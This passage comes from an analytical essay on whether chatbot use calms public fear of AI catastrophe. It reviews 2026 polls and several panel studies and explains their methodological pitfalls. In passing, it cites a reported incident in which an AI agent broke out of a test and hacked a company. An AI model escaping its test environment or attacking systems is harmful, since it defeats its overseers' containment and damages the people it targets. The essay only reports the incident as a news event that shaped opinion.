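| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | Significant risk or almost certain | 37% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |
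| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Very concerned about human survival | 38% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

The strongest answers alone make up 33% to 38% of responses in the September and October polls, even though the questions differed. Headline figures range from a third of Americans to three-quarters mostly because they differ in how many moderate answers they include.

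The October poll also found that half of Americans thought AI was good for them personally, while 57% thought it was bad for society. At least some people must have held both views, which suggests that being comfortable with one's own use of AI doesn't easily make people comfortable with AI in general.

### How much concern rose in September

No pollster seems to have asked the same question about catastrophe just before and just after the September warnings. Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% have no earlier figures for comparison, and YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives show change over three years.

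Answers to the questions that pollsters repeated changed less than the headlines suggest. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days ending 20 September. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but with 1,277 respondents, a 3-point change could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, slightly below the 55% it had found in March.

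Other polls suggest that concern about AI is rising but don't show how much fear of catastrophe has grown. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, from the same week as the Reuters/Ipsos poll, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that by the end of the month, 64% of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly.

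Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered Chapman University's list of the ten greatest American fears for the first time, with harm to politics third and harm to the economy seventh. But Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that this was also the first year the researchers asked specifically about such fears, so AI's entry does not by itself show that fear rose. The researchers collected the answers in April, before the September warnings. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 46% were afraid of it harming politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it.

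### Whether the rise counts against habituation

Since 2023, chatbot use has more than doubled, and none of the main national poll series on concern is clearly below where it started. This counts against the prediction that public caution will decline as adoption grows. Use could still lower concern even if concern rises overall, because it might have risen further if fewer people had used chatbots.

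Quinnipiac's results give little sign that the September news caused dishabituation, making people uneasy again about the AI they already used, as supporters of the habituation claim could argue. The share expecting AI to harm their daily lives was no higher than in March, even though nearly three-quarters of people were concerned about future systems. It seems more likely that people had learned of a danger they had never encountered when using chatbots. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a company is also a good example of what Slovic's group called signals, small accidents that can frighten people without killing anyone.

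Someone who counts every fall in concern as habituation and every rise as dishabituation has a theory that no poll can contradict. To test it, a pollster would need to ask users and non-users the same question before and after the news. Suppose that in August 40% of users and 48% of non-users are concerned about extinction, and that the 8-point gap really is an effect of use. Three results in late September would mean different things:

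- Users rise to 55% and non-users to 63%. The news has alarmed both groups equally, and use still lowers concern by 8 points.
- Both groups rise to 60%. The news has wiped out the calming effect, as dishabituation would.
- Users rise to 65% and non-users to 60%. People with experience of AI have taken the news as a stronger warning than people without it.

Data from the following months would help to separate these explanations. If dishabituation revived users' fear, that fear should fade again as harmless use continues, so users should calm down faster than non-users once the headlines stop. If both groups calm down at the same rate, it is probably just because they have stopped hearing about the danger. The clearest evidence against the habituation claim would be a large study finding that, over a long quiet period, people who start using chatbots remain as concerned about catastrophe as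 similar people who don't.

### Belief in extinction and political priority

Even people who expect AI to end humanity rarely treat it as a leading political issue. The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters polled, 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

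These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, about 5% put AI in their top two. Jain's figures are rounded, so the true percentages could differ by a few points, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly more likely to give AI priority than those who didn't. About two-thirds of the voters who gave AI priority didn't think extinction likely, and presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

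A single poll can't show that people have grown so used to AI that even extinction no longer worries them. Habituation is a decline in a response, and one poll can't show whether AI was ever a higher priority for these voters. The question also asked only for their top two priorities, so a voter who can't pay her rent or her medical bills might leave out AI however much it frightens her. Others may think that no politician can do anything about it. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center, Labow found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

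Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggest that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made an exception for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most present. If Jain and Yank-Jacobs are right, AI could become a high priority very quickly after a crisis. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 gave little idea of how strongly voters would react.

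Jain's explanation is that voters give AI low priority because they have had too little contact with the danger, and that contact would make them care more. Habituation would mean almost the reverse, that voters have had plenty of contact with AI and it has dulled their response. Both explanations predict low priority in June 2026, so the poll can't distinguish between them. A voter like Marta, whose job is at risk, could even move AI into her top two priorities while her fear of extinction falls.

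## Studies that follow attitudes as people gain experience

Panel studies survey the same people more than once, so unlike national polls, they can show whether the people who started using chatbots were the ones whose worry changed.

Each person's change still has to be compared with that of similar people who don't use chatbots, because other events can also affect fear over the same period. Suppose Marta's fear stays at 7 out of 10 after she starts using a chatbot, while bad news raises fear by one point among similar people who never use one. If the news would otherwise have raised her fear by the same amount, she is a point calmer than she would have been without the chatbot. But the news may not affect both groups equally, because someone who works with AI every day may follow news about it more closely than someone who avoids it.

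### Views from before ChatGPT

In the spring of 2022, Danish researchers asked people whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. In 2024, they asked the same people again, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. The 5,899 people who answered both times were about 65 on average, and half had diabetes because the survey grew out of diabetes research.

By 2024, 1,195 of the participants had chosen on their own to try ChatGPT. Their answers from before ChatGPT existed show how they already differed from those who hadn't tried it.

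| View of AI in healthcare in 2022 | Later tried ChatGPT | Did not try it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 62% | 35% |
| Benefits equal risks | 17% | 19% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Don't know | 19% | 43% |

This is a selection effect. A survey that compared the two groups only in 2024 could have made a difference that already existed two years earlier look like an effect of ChatGPT. The future users were only slightly less likely to see mainly risks. The larger difference was that more of them had an opinion, and a favourable one.

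Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who tried ChatGPT had come to see mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of those who didn't. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of coming to see mainly benefits, rather than staying unsure, were about three times as high among those who tried it. If ChatGPT caused the whole 15-point gap, it changed the views of about 34 people, or 3% of all those who tried it.

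Among people who already had an opinion, those who tried ChatGPT were less likely to become unsure than those who didn't, but trying it didn't detectably move them towards seeing benefits or risks. The habituation claim is mainly about people who are already worried, and only about 32 of those who tried ChatGPT had seen mainly risks in 2022, which is too few to show whether using it calmed them.

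Even unsure people may have shifted in both directions. When the researchers analysed the answers without weighting them to match the wider population, unsure people who tried ChatGPT also had more than twice the odds of coming to see mainly risks. Trying a chatbot may help people form an opinion without determining which opinion they form.

Over the same two years, the share of all participants who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled to 6.7%. Both trends were weaker among people who had tried ChatGPT, which is what we would expect if using it partly offset the effect of bad news. But the researchers asked about ChatGPT use only in 2024, so some people may have become more positive about AI before they tried ChatGPT.

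Only 13% of those who had tried ChatGPT used it often, so this is mostly evidence about trying a chatbot rather than using one routinely. The study also measured acceptance of AI in healthcare, not fear of catastrophe.

### Ten months with a favourite assistant

A team at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, followed more regular users. The team surveyed Americans six times, about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025 (Ehrhardt, *From Creepiness to Delegation*). The number of participants fell from 1,007 in the first survey to 434 in the last. Participants rated their favourite AI system on qualities such as usefulness, creepiness and trustworthiness.

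The team also measured how much work people would hand over to AI. Luther and Kimmerle report in *Handing over the Pen?* that participants chose how much help they wanted with eight writing tasks, on a four-point scale. IWM Tübingen's guide to the panel's data, *Database API Reference* (2025), lists the tasks, which range from a work email to a condolence card. In the first survey, people who found AI more trustworthy and humanlike wanted to hand over more.

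WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, a podcast summary, describes a six-wave study of more than 1,000 Americans over ten months, almost certainly the Tübingen panel. It reports that people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity made them steadily more comfortable with AI. The decline was largest for personal matters, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable. The summary is second-hand and gives no figures, so the decline could be small.

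WRKdefined interprets the pattern as people learning which tasks suit the tool (calibration) rather than simply getting used to it (habituation). Marta might stop asking the chatbot for help with condolence cards after one comes out stilted, but keep using it for invoices. She would trust it less with some tasks without finding it any more dangerous. Reluctance to disclose information is also mostly about privacy. For example, one statement on the panel's disclosure scale is "The way that AI monitors its users makes me feel uneasy".

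The reported decline therefore counts against the idea that exposure alone makes people increasingly comfortable with AI. It can't show whether they fear a catastrophe less, because someone can lose interest in a tool and stop fearing it at the same time.

Ehrhardt's analysis is better for finding out what drives such changes because it compares each person with her own average. Suppose Marta rates her assistant's creepiness at 4, 3 and 2 in three surveys, while a colleague rates his at 6, 5 and 4. Subtracting their averages, 3 and 5, gives +1, 0 and −1 for both, so the colleague's general tendency to find AI creepier no longer affects the comparison. Ehrhardt then tests whether people who find their assistant less creepy than usual in one survey trust it more than usual in the next. The same method could relate changes in chatbot use to later changes in fear.

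To study how attitudes change with experience, researchers have to measure chatbot use in every survey, because people don't always use a chatbot more as time passes. In one study of 222 Dutch students, use fell over eight months. The Tübingen team asked about use in every survey, on a scale from "never" to "several times a day".

As in any panel, something else, such as a new job, can still change both chatbot use and fear at the same time. People may also be most willing to open an account in a month when they feel unusually calm about AI. Their worry would then tend to rise back to its normal level, which could look as if the chatbot had alarmed them.

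### When everyone hears the same news

The Tübingen panel had no group of committed non-users whose answers could show the effect of news alone. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends_Wave6*, the questionnaire for the last survey, limits participation to people who already used AI or were open to using it soon. General hostility to AI may therefore have contributed to the decline in delegation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, though most of that period came after the panel ended.

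*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) followed Dutch adults through 2023 to see whether news coverage of ChatGPT would set off a moral panic, a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Participants who had heard of ChatGPT rated how much it would affect society, and whether it would make society worse or better, on seven-point scales. The researchers combined people's reading habits with an analysis of 2,056 news articles to estimate what coverage each person had seen in the four weeks before each survey.

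Participants showed no panic over the year. They came to expect ChatGPT to have a slightly smaller effect on society and became slightly more positive about that effect. People who saw more coverage of ChatGPT heard of it sooner, but the coverage made no detectable difference to how large or harmful they expected its effects to be.

The habituation claim predicts this kind of calming, but the study can't link it to chatbot use. Dubèl and colleagues asked whether people had tried ChatGPT or used it regularly, but grouped them with people who had only heard of it. Both users and non-users may have lost interest. People who came to expect a smaller effect may also have decided that ChatGPT was overhyped, without feeling any safer.

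The result also doesn't rule out that news can alarm people. The tone of Dutch coverage was fairly stable in 2023, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell, so there was no wave of frightening stories whose effect the researchers could have measured. Comparing people who read more news with people who read less also misses the effect of anything that both groups hear from friends.

Attitudes in Switzerland seemed to move the other way. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of about 1,500 people in early 2022 with one of about as many in the summer of 2023, by which time 45% had tried ChatGPT. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, such as whether to grant a loan or release a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from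 24% to 30%. The share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

This "two-wave" study appears to have surveyed two separate samples rather than the same people twice. A survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region each time, the answers were anonymous, and the researchers compared the waves with a test meant for independent samples. Like a pair of national polls, the results show that Swiss opinion shifted, but not whether the views of people who took up ChatGPT shifted more or less than others' did.

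The researchers measured acceptance of AI in particular decisions and deliberately excluded catastrophe. They told participants to disregard "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", such as Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Participants who followed that instruction could have become more or less afraid of such a system without changing their answers.

Timing may explain part of the difference between the two countries. The Swiss comparison starts before ChatGPT came out, so it includes any initial shock. The Dutch ratings are of ChatGPT itself, so they could only begin after its launch, when some of that shock may already have been wearing off. The questions also differ, and a person can decide that ChatGPT will change society less than she first thought but still object to software deciding who leaves prison.

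### Who drops out

More than half of the Tübingen participants had dropped out by the last survey. The Dutch study had 2,216 participants in its first survey and 1,128 in its fifth. After removing careless respondents and making other exclusions, the researchers analyzed only 750 people's responses to the fifth survey.

When people drop out of a panel, its average fear can fall even if nobody has become less afraid. Suppose a panel starts with 500 people who like AI and rate their fear at 3 out of 10, and 500 who dislike it and rate their fear at 7. If 100 of the first group and 400 of the second tire of the questions and leave, the average falls from 5 to 3.8.

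Researchers can avoid this error by comparing the later answers of the 500 people who stayed in the study with the same people's earlier answers, which also averaged 3.8. But the results then describe mostly people who like AI, and miss anyone who became frightened, deleted their chatbot account and ignored the next survey invitation.

In the Tübingen panel, this kind of dropout would probably have made the decline in delegation look smaller, since people who lose interest in AI are the most likely to leave. If so, the decline among everyone who started could be larger than reported.

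*From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) describes the problem in a much smaller panel of museum staff, which shrank from 23 people in 2023 to 19 in 2026. Both of the panel's collection researchers had left before the 2025 interviews, including one of the strongest opponents of AI. The paper therefore warns against concluding from the later interviews that attitudes simply softened.

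New participants can also distort a trend. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a small study of how people solve problems with AI, reports that the share of participants who considered a certain use of AI to be cheating fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%. It suggests that people went through a phase of experimentation. But those shares represent 14 of 21 participants in the first wave, 14 of 36 in the second and 16 of 23 in the third. The dip could have come entirely from the larger second wave including more people with relaxed views.

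Repeated questioning may also change the people who stay in a study, an effect called panel conditioning. The museum study notes that yearly interviews about AI could lead people to pay more attention to it and rehearse a story of personal growth. The Tübingen participants had even more practice. The last survey alone took 25 to 35 minutes, and every survey included 18 true-or-false statements about AI, including one that language models' statements are always correct. After six rounds, a person might hand over less to AI because the surveys had made her think about its errors. A group that answered only the first and last surveys would help show how much the questioning mattered.

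### Change in use and fear of catastrophe

These studies measured acceptance of AI in healthcare and other decisions, trust in AI, willingness to delegate to it, or the effects people expect it to have on society. None examined whether a person's belief that AI will cause a catastrophe changed as their chatbot use changed.

The Tübingen panel comes closest because it recorded both use and general attitudes to AI in all six surveys. Its attitude scale includes the statement "I am afraid of AI", but the researchers average the response with those to 11 other statements. If a respondent's agreement with it fell by a full point on the five-point scale and their other answers stayed the same, their score would change by only 0.08. The processed data include the average but not the separate answers, so studying fear alone would require the original responses.

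Other questions cover how concerned people feel when they think about AI and how likely they think it is to harm their lives. The creepiness scale includes "I have an indefinable fear", but users answer it about their favourite assistant. Lower scores on that scale over time would support only the first step of the habituation claim, that people grow comfortable with the product itself.

The 434 people who took the last survey would be enough to detect a moderate link between change in use and change in fear. A panel of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13. But the true correlation would have to be stronger, because answers to a single question also vary between surveys for trivial reasons, such as a bad night's sleep. If only 40% of the variation in measured changes in fear were real, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.13, even if the researchers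 measured use perfectly.

Adding questions to an existing panel about how much people dread an AI catastrophe and how likely they think it is would cost far less than a year-long experiment. Researchers would need to include people who don't plan to use AI and keep surveying those who stop using it. People who change their habits between surveys would be the most informative, and because chatbots are now so common, many of them will be people who stop.
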